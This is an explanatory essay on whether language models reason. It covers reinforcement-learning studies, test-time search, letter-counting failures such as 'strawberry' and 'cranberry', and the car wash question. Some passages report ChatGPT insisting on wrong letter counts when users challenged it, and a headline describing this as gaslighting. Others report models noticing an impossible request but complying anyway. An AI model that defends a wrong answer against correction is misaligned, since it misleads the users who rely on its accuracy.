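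Checking worked far better on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the programming test. An open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But the same tests both selected and graded the fixes, so 56% is what a perfect checker would achieve. The hard bound also appeared in the study, where a family of small models called Pythia solved none of a set of contest programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

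Most real questions have no perfect checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. If a model is right 5% of the time, only about a third of the accepted answers will be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises developers to re-measure a checker's error rate whenever they change the model that generates the answers, and not to assume that a majority vote among AI judges converges on the truth.

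The severity of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill feared depends on the quality of the proposed steps. In a proof of 20 steps with ten options at each, blind search faces 10^20 combinations. A model that picks a good step 80% of the time completes the proof in about 1.2% of attempts, so it needs about 87 attempts on average. At 90% per step, it needs about eight. This supports Hoel in one respect, since a modest improvement in the model helps as much as a tenfold increase in search. It also means that search with a good model is far more efficient than the blind search of the 1970s.

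### How a reasoning model learns

Reasoning models don't need any of this machinery. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one. The first version, R1-Zero, learned like this:

1. DeepSeek started with a base model and a prompt telling it to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The model attempted each question 16 times.
3. A program checked the final answers, running any code against test cases, and gave a reward for each correct one. It also rewarded the right layout, but it did not judge the reasoning.
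4. Each attempt got a score, equal to its reward minus the average for the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
5. Training made the attempts with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. The cycle ran 10,400 times, with 32 questions each time.

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards whatever the four had in common. Nobody shows it how to reason, but as training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning.

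Training raised the single-attempt score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of about 62 points. DeepSeek then took a majority vote among the model's answers to each question, which added about nine points and brought the score to 86.7%. Some of the gain from training may not reflect better mathematical ability, because the questions had been public for most of a year and a base model can lose marks by laying out its answer badly. Still, the two techniques differ in kind, and training clearly had the larger effect.

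R1 answers a question by writing one long chain of text, with no separate program generating and comparing drafts. The model may try and abandon several approaches within that chain, so "search" fairly describes part of the process. But Hoel described the new systems as search coupled to a model whose own ability had stopped rising, and training changes the model itself. A version of his bound can still apply to the training, because if all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

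### Whether training moves the bound

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Hoel's side. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better on one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

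The base models might have been guessing. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these and produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. The researchers concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but slightly narrows the range of problems it can solve.

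Later work on a much smaller model supports this, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts. Longer training produced a real but modest gain in reasoning.

Other researchers have exceeded the bound in controlled experiments. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game about sorting robots, so it could not have appeared in any model's training data. On one family of puzzles, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba failed all 128 attempts. Ordinary training, which rewards only complete solutions, did not help, as expected when every attempt scores zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that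 a program passed, so that the model could begin to learn, and afterwards went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles held back from training.

So the strong form of the claim, that training can only bring out what the base model could already do, is false. But in another part of the study, the trained models still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution, not just harder versions or new combinations of what they had practised. This is roughly what Marcus would expect, given his distinction between interpolation and extrapolation.

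Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training lowered their models' pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then identified problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them in each of three rounds, and continued the training. That raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. A critic could fairly reply that the new ability came from the teacher who wrote the solutions.

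All these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and it's unclear how far they apply to the largest commercial systems. They also depend on a debatable idea of ability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if it succeeds once in 256 attempts, which is a sensible way to study what training adds. But a student who gets the right answer once in 256 attempts, and can't tell which one it is, is not as good at maths as a student who gets it right the first time. In the ordinary sense, the trained model reasons better. The evidence doesn't settle whether it has learned new ways to reason or has become much more reliable at the old ones, though in these experiments the gain was mostly in reliability.

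### Comparisons with the reasoning set aside

If Hoel is right about the underlying models, newer ones should do little better than GPT-4 once the extra thinking is taken into account. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) came close to testing this in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* They gave leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 the same 300 true-or-false logic puzzles, which used made-up facts that contradict reality and included irrelevant statements. They tried several prompts, from the question alone to detailed instructions on how to reason.

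| Model | Bare question | "Think step by step" | One worked example | Best result with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 75% | 94% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 93% | 93% | 95.3% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% |

When given only the question, GPT-4 usually wrote just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens. McGinness and Baumgartner infer that OpenAI had made the newer model answer step by step, through training or a hidden prompt, and they attribute most of the improvement from 2023 to 2024 to this change. No 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4 when GPT-4 had a worked example to follow.

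This supports Hoel's account of that period, but the puzzles were too easy to support much more. With the best prompt, GPT-4 solved all but about four of the 300, so no later model could have shown a large improvement. Prompting also didn't always help, since simply telling GPT-4 or o3 to think step by step lowered its score.

A harder test gives Hoel better support. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions drawn from real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GPT-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, scored negligibly higher than GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that base models may have converged on tasks of this kind. But they also say their results don't mean that progress has stalled, and they found that reasoning helped in all four fields, which counts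 against Hoel's prediction that it would do little for subjects such as biology. For example, DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1 share a base model, but on questions about whether a molecule meets a standard rule of thumb for drugs, V3.1 scored 65% without reasoning and R1 scored 100% with it.

By contrast, the 2026 study of time horizons without written reasoning suggests that base models did not plateau after GPT-4. It found that these horizons doubled every year, which would make an eightfold gain in the three years after GPT-4.

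Neither result shows whether larger pre-training runs have begun to produce better models again since 2025. Reinforcement learning may account for some of a model's skill even when it answers without reasoning. Accuracy on the scientific questions rose with size from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, so size still matters within one family, but GPT-5 was only marginally better than o3. Isolating the effect of pre-training would require comparing two models with different pre-training runs and identical training afterwards.

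### When longer thinking stops helping

Thinking longer is not a dependable substitute for a better model, because too much of it can lower accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested small models trained on R1's output, inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning to make it continue. On school maths problems, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Spending the same 16,000 tokens on separate attempts and taking a vote raised accuracy by about ten points instead.

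They found that the model's answers became more scattered the longer it thought, and they call the early gains an illusion caused by this randomness. That seems too strong, because the model did answer more questions correctly. Forcing a small model past its natural stopping point is also weak evidence about one that has learned when to stop.

Models also overthink when nobody forces them to continue reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links longer reasoning to models abandoning correct answers, though this could partly be because hard questions produce both long chains and mistakes. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes computation from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that models tend to think too long about easy problems and not long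 enough about hard ones.

### What it costs

Hoel's other objection was expense. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published when o1 was announced, showed the model's accuracy on AIME rising with the computation spent on each answer, plotted on a logarithmic scale. Hoel quoted Lovely, who pointed out that this means exponentially rising costs for steady gains. If every ten points of accuracy took ten times the computation, going from 50% to 80% would cost a thousand times as much. Lovely imagined a system that outdid human experts but cost $1 billion to run on a day's worth of tasks.

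Pre-training also has diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before, yet it produced GPT-4. But a developer pays for pre-training once and for thinking every time someone asks a question.

The most capable models can be expensive. Of the 86 hardest scientific questions, GPT-5-pro got nine right that every other model got wrong, but it costs 12 times as much as GPT-5. The cost of a given level of ability can fall quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra for a fraction of the price less than three months after Astra's release. Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. In the 2024 experiments on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. That comparison again assumes a perfect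 checker.

Training can also reduce the computation needed at answer time. If a base model needs 64 attempts to solve a problem and its trained version needs one, the developer has used computation during training to avoid repeating that search for each answer. DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train much smaller models, and Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model in this way, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, widens the range of problems a model can solve. Answers found through long search can therefore be used to train a model that needs less computation, so the starting point for later searches is less fixed than Hoel assumed.

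## Letter counting: why models fail and how far it is fixed

Hoel's example of a question that models still got wrong was how many Rs are in "strawberry". There are three, but in 2024 the leading chatbots regularly answered two. The question became famous because anyone can check the answer. Letter counting is also useful to researchers because a one-line program can check the answers, so they can ask a model thousands of these questions and measure how often it fails.

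### From tokens to a count

A person who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters. GPT-4 received three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", according to Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. Each token reaches the model as a number that stands for the whole chunk, so the input contains no letters at all. To answer correctly, the model has to:

1. recall how each token is spelled,
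2. find the Rs in each spelling,
3. add them up (1 + 0 + 2), and
4. give the total as its answer.

Many explanations split "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "raw" and "berry", which together contain one R too many. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) uses this split and gives the tokens' R counts as one, one and two, which add up to four.

A model has to learn spellings from its training text, often many times for the same word, because capitals, spaces and punctuation change the tokens. Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens in the variants of "strawberry" that they listed, and 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary.

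Models still learn to spell fairly well. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma2-9B, a small open model, correctly spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words. It did much worse at detecting whether a word contained a given letter. For some letters, its false alarms outnumbered its correct detections by about ten to one. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, another small model, checked "hello" letter by letter and correctly found no "a", but then concluded that "a" was the fifth letter.

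A model can also locate every letter correctly and still miscount them. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a software vendor's page that asks several models the same question once each, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder correctly placed the Rs in "Strawberry" at positions 3, 8 and 9, then said there were exactly two.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested counting separately from spelling by giving 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asking how many there were. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best result was 627. One frontier model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

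Hardly any English word has 50 letters, so these limits can't explain a wrong answer about "strawberry". But the study gives the critics some support, because progress on this task has been slow. The median limit rose only 1.6-fold from the oldest group of models to the newest, while the amount of text models could take in grew about 80-fold.

### How much tokenization explains

Most explanations of the strawberry error attribute it to tokenization. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench*. They drew 175,000 strings from ordinary text, with equal numbers of each length from four to ten characters. They asked seven models four kinds of question about the strings and told them to reply with only a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

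| Model | How often a letter occurs | How many different letters | Position of a letter's first occurrence | Position of its last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
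| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |

The strawberry type of question, in the first column of scores, was the easiest of the four. GPT-4o made half as many errors on it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but larger models did not always do better. Mistral-7B beat a Llama model ten times as large.

Uzan and Pinter then measured how the models' accuracy correlated with features of each word. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and −1 or 1 when one exactly predicts the other. For letter counting, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with accuracy (an average of −0.05 across the models, and 0.01 for GPT-4o). Word length correlated more strongly (−0.21), and the number of times the letter occurred correlated most strongly (−0.31). Models were more likely to fail when a letter occurred several times, and they tended to count too few.

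This rules out one simple version of the tokenization theory, in which a model has the same chance of misremembering each token. If that chance were 5%, the model would fail on 5% of one-token words and about 14% of three-token words. But tokenization could still contribute to the errors. When a word of a given length has fewer tokens, the tokens are longer on average, so the model has more letters to recall for each one. That could cancel out the benefit of having fewer tokens. All seven models also read tokens, so the study can't compare them with a model that reads letters.

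Tokens clearly did matter on the questions about position. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and this was the strongest relationship the researchers measured for that model. Knowing that "berry" contains two Rs is apparently easier than knowing where in the token they are.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 letters against 3.2 for English, so more of their letters are visible to the model. If models relied on familiarity with the words, English should have been easier. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no significant difference, but random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. This is better evidence that tokenization is the cause than CharBench provides, because the two sets of strings had the same lengths. However,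 it comes from eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones.

Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of very small models, with up to about 800 million parameters, on the same text in the same order, but gave one model in each pair the spelling of each token as well. On 2,450 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, the spelling information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. This is evidence that missing spelling information causes some of the errors. But a model given the spellings still got nearly three in four questions wrong, so something else must also cause errors, at least in models this small.

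### Whether the right count gets lost inside the model

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the letter count inside these layers. They tested small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally among one, two and three. The models had to give the count as their first token.

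Most of the models did little better than guessing, which would score 33%. The Alibaba and Google models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet the right count seemed to be present inside the models. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the count from the numbers inside a layer, and tested it on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers. It did noticeably worse at the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.

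Datta and colleagues also worked out what each model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. The last one or two layers moved probability away from the right count and towards the model's habitual answer. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. They conclude that the models often have the right answer and then suppress it.

That goes a little further than the evidence. They traced the layers only for questions that the model got wrong, about 100 per model, and in those cases a wrong answer must have overtaken the right one by the end. The probe's success is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled words to turn the model's internal numbers into a count, and the model itself may never have taken that step. The experiment does show that the information needed to count was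 there, so "the model can't see the letters" is not a full explanation.

Dai and Fan found a similar pattern in six larger open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, when the models counted repeated items. Beyond the length at which a model started to fail, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true count, but the last layer did not pass it on. So the pattern isn't confined to the smallest models, though nobody has looked for it inside a leading commercial one.

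Datta and colleagues also say that making models larger doesn't help, based on comparing models of about 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 9 billion. CharBench covered a far wider range of sizes, and GPT-4o got 89.5% on it while answering with only a number. Some of that difference may come from the questions. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "one" could do quite well on ordinary words, but it would get only a third right on a set where the answers were split equally among one, two and three.

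### Teaching GPT-4o to count

If tokenization made counting impossible, training could not fix it. Conde and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They asked it how many Rs there were in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% wrong. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a separate set of 7,790 words with the right counts. They repeated the experiment with "a" and "m", and tested each version of the model on all three letters. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

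| Model | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

A few thousand examples removed about 95% of the errors on the letter in question. The model received the same tokens as before, so it must have already known how many Rs they contained or been able to learn it.

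Some of the skill carried over to letters not used in training. Conde and colleagues compare this to a person who learns to count one letter and can then count any other. The comparison holds for "m" but not for "a", where training on "r" or "m" made no real difference. A model that had learned a general method of counting would have improved on "a" as well. Training seems more likely to have taught facts about particular letters in particular tokens, plus something more general that helped with some letters. The researchers don't explain why "a" was different.

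A developer could therefore have fixed letter counting quite cheaply at any time, letter by letter. Conde and colleagues point out that the task has no practical value, since an ordinary program does it better, and this may be why developers did not bother for so long. Because a fix can cover some letters and not others, a model's success on one well-known question shows little about how it will do on the next.

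### Blueberry

In August 2025, within days of GPT-5's release, a user asked it how many Bs are in "blueberry", and it answered three instead of two. Another user's conversation spread much further because ChatGPT kept answering three no matter how often he argued. Altman then said that GPT-5's router had been broken at the time, making the model seem much less capable than it was.

A programmer tested this with a script that repeatedly put the same questions, with no other instructions, to ten models: three versions of GPT-5 (Chat, Mini and Nano), OpenAI's two open models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He began with "strawberry" and asked each model 100 times. Nine were right every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two and sometimes four.

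He then asked about the Bs in "blueberry" 274 times per model. Most of the models were again right every time, including some that wrote no separate reasoning. If a model makes no mistakes in 274 attempts, its true error rate is very probably below about 1%. GPT-5 Chat, which had been perfect on "strawberry", often got "blueberry" wrong. In some replies it first answered three, then spelled the word out and corrected itself. In others it listed examples to support its answer, including one spelled "blueberrby". The broken router can't be the reason, because he called GPT-5 Chat directly. He also got the same poor results from OpenAI's own service as from the intermediary he had used first.

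The programmer did not think tokenization fully explained the error. The user in the viral conversation had written "blueberry" several ways, including with the letters separated so that each was its own token, and GPT-5 still counted three Bs. Most of the other nine models counted correctly, though they also read tokens and a limit built into all language models should have affected them too.

He suspected that the companies had put the strawberry question into their training data, and GPT-5 Chat's results are good evidence for this. The two questions are almost identical, so a model that could count letters in general probably wouldn't be perfect on one and unreliable on the other. The model may also have learned to answer "three", the correct count for "strawberry", to any question of that form, but this is only a guess and doesn't fit later errors on similar words.

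### Strawberry after training, cranberry without it

"Trained on the question" can mean several things. By 2025 the web was full of articles about the Rs in "strawberry", so a new model's pre-training data would have included the right answer whether or not its developer wanted this. The developer might also have added the question deliberately in post-training. Or it might have put a fixed answer into the software around the model, which would not involve training. In each case, an outside user would see the model answer the famous question correctly but fail on close variants.

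Rabe and colleagues found on 16 November 2025 that the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. But ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini all failed on slight variations, such as misspelled and made-up words. Gemini failed when "strawberry" had an extra R and a parenthesis. The researchers say they found these failures in only a few attempts, but they were looking for failures and don't report how many variations the models got right. They also published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question.

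In December 2025, the technology news site Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 still got even the famous question wrong, counting two Rs in "strawberry", while Claude, Gemini, Grok and others counted three. Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, also got it right. This suggests that the error came more from which OpenAI model ChatGPT used, or how it used it, than from OpenAI's models in general.

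On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account on X announced, with the words "at long last" and a picture, that it could now count the Rs in "strawberry". Users replied the same day with "cranberry", which also has three Rs, and one posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but counted two Rs in "cranberry". When the reporter questioned the answer, ChatGPT attributed the mistake to a counting error.

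9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that ChatGPT repeatedly said "cranberry" has one R. Both articles raise the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry" as a special case. Neither has direct evidence of this, and training on the question would explain the failures just as well. Either way, OpenAI had patched "strawberry" in the product most people use without fixing letter counting in general.

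### Immediate answers, reasoning and code

By mid-2026 the leading models could answer the strawberry question. Opper asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash once each, and all four answered three. Fable 5's reply mentioned that the question was a famous test case, which confirms that it had encountered the question before. Nobody seems to have published a systematic letter-counting test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so it's unclear how reliable the newest models are on words that aren't famous. The evidence from late 2026 consists of tests of other models and a few viral videos, and the results differ considerably depending on how the system arrives at its answer.

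Models are still weak at counting letters when they answer immediately. GPT-4o got between a tenth and a seventh of its letter counts wrong this way, and small models do far worse. *SyntaxBench*, from October 2026, tested a related task, counting all the characters in a word. Without reasoning, models got 97.7% right for English words that formed one token and 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. Larni and colleagues attribute the drop to tokenization, although words with more tokens are usually longer too. Larger models did better. When the prompt included four worked examples, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

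Reasoning helps because a model that writes out "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" puts the letters into the text it is working from, usually as separate tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did this with "blueberry" in the 2025 test, even without a separate reasoning stage. In *SyntaxBench*, reasoning raised accuracy from 46.2% to 75% on the words with the most tokens. But when asked whether a string was a palindrome, Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

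Spelling a word out correctly also doesn't guarantee a correct count. In September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many Es there are in "seventeen", which has four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that it spelled the word correctly about five times but answered three every time. The voice mode had said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger one and had not done so here. Husk asked why it didn't do this when a user challenged the answer, and the employee called that a good point. A year earlier, GPT-5's router had also given users a weaker model when a better one was available.

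Husk later put the same question to an AI teacher. Attack of the Fanboy's *A test with an AI teacher goes wrong over the word ‘seventeen’*, from November 2026, doesn't name the model the teacher runs on. This time the system misspelled "seventeen" as S-E-V-E-E-N and told Husk that he had added a T. Videos like these show only that the errors still happen in products on sale.

Reasoning has also made models better at questions about letter position, but an answer can take minutes. In January 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) described a task in which the second letters of successive sentences had to spell "CODE". DeepSeek's R1, GPT-4o and a Gemini model used the first letters instead. OpenAI's o1 pro got it right after four minutes and ten seconds. The hardest task in *SyntaxBench* gives a model a text of 200 to 500 words and asks for the characters between two numbered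 positions. The best score was 6.75%, but the benchmark covers only open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

The most dependable method is to have the model write and run a short program to count the letters, because software works on letters. For a single word, the model can then go wrong only by not using the program or by copying the word into it incorrectly. Many assistants can run code, but one that treats the question as too easy to need it will answer from memory, which may be how the cranberry mistakes arose.

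Models make errors when copying long, repetitive text. Dai and Fan asked two models just to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, the message a model uses to pass data to a program. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors, so a program would have returned an exact count of the wrong string. Across 77 models that they could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median counting limit unchanged. A person can tick off identical items while counting, but when a model writes "that makes 40", nothing in the row shows which item it had reached.

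## Whether simple errors show a lack of intelligence

Marcus treats mistakes like these as evidence about reasoning in general. Early in 2026, he wrote that language models still "make boneheaded errors" and that reasoning was still one of their core problems. The argument is that a child can answer the question by thinking about it and the model can't, so the model doesn't think. Its unstated premise is that whatever is easy for people is easy for anything that can reason. We don't judge people by that rule. Most adults understand multiplication even though they can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, as a pocket calculator easily can.

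A model may make a simple error for at least three reasons. It may lack the ability altogether. It may have a blind spot caused by how it receives the input, as when it has to count the letters in a word it receives as tokens. Or it may have the ability but use it unreliably. Each explanation would lead to different results when researchers vary the test.

| Explanation | Ask the same question many times | Change the form of the input | Reword the question or prompt the model to check its goal |
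|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Nearly always wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong, above all on new examples |
| Blind spot in the input | Wrong, or right by luck | Right once the input shows what was hidden | Little change |
| Unreliable use | Often a mixture of right and wrong | Little change | Often right |

Simple errors support Marcus's conclusion only if they come from a missing ability. The mixture in the last row is typical but not guaranteed, because a model can also never use an ability it has until something in the prompt triggers it.

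### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post said to walk. The question contains every word a model needs, so the error is unlikely to come from something the chatbots couldn't see in the input.

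*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich's post for the software vendor Opper, reports that the company put the question to 53 models and made them choose between the two answers. On a single try, 11 correctly chose to drive. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never were. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. Two models from the search company Perplexity chose the correct answer by accident, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. When Opper repeated the test ten times, one of them made the same argument every time but concluded that the person should walk.

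Wunderlich concluded that the right answer wasn't accessible to the 33 models that always failed. That seems to be wrong for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked that model a nearly identical question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, it was never right. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, and all the additions together raised it to 100%. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the same kind of instructions produced 100 correct answers out of 100 when used alone, but between 0% and 30% when they were part of a long prompt of the sort companies use in their products.

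In Jo's result, the model seems to have an ability that it doesn't use. But a prompt could also push a model towards "drive" without making it take the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish these explanations, using 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, the person should walk. A model that only favours the cautious choice gets the original question right and the edited one wrong. Human raters checked every pair, and then ten models answered each question seven times. The table shows how often some of them chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

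| | When the hidden requirement applied | When the edit had removed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models changed their answers about as dependably as the raters did, which is hard to explain if they lack the ability. The raters' figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers also used the raters' agreement to decide which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would have ranked first on a test with only the original questions. It came fourth under paired scoring because it often applied a requirement that wasn't there.

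The ten models did worst on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, they answered 73% of these correctly, compared with at least 92% for every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Another of Li and colleagues' findings gives the critics more support. They took seven open models and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking, and these six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance in nearly the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, except that needing the car at the car wash shifted them towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A person who realises that the car has to be there says "drive"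 at any distance, whereas these models seem to weigh the need for the car against the short walk. That resembles Marcus's description of models that don't grasp abstract rules. However, the largest of the seven had about 120 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading commercial systems because it requires access to the models' exact probabilities.

The paired test also gives some reason to doubt the prompting results. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions for reaching its goal. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Jo did not include a version of the question in which walking was correct, so some of the rise to 85% may have come from prompting that favoured driving in general.

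### Selected failures and human illusions

People share chatbots' funny mistakes far more often than their routine correct answers, so viral failures are a selected sample. Researchers sometimes select failures too. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues built 1,145 requests that make no physical sense, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that encourage calculation. They kept requests that a strong model had failed on, and say the collection is meant to expose weaknesses rather than estimate how common they are. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases.

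DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show how much the choice of questions matters. It was the best of ten models on Li and colleagues' pairs but tenth of 12 on Wu and colleagues' traps, where it avoided only 14.4%. The tests also differ in format, and choosing between two options, as in Li and colleagues' test, is easier than noticing unprompted that a request is impossible. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on a broader set of 142 everyday questions with a hidden requirement, which Li and colleagues did not build around one model's failures. An error rate of about one in six is far too high for an assistant people depend on, but much lower than the car wash posts suggest.

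Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. They took requests where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked it only about the physical fact. Each of four models gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. This is good evidence for those cases, but the retest left out requests where the model never mentioned a problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, those made up 41% of all requests, compared with 13% in which it noticed the problem and complied. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

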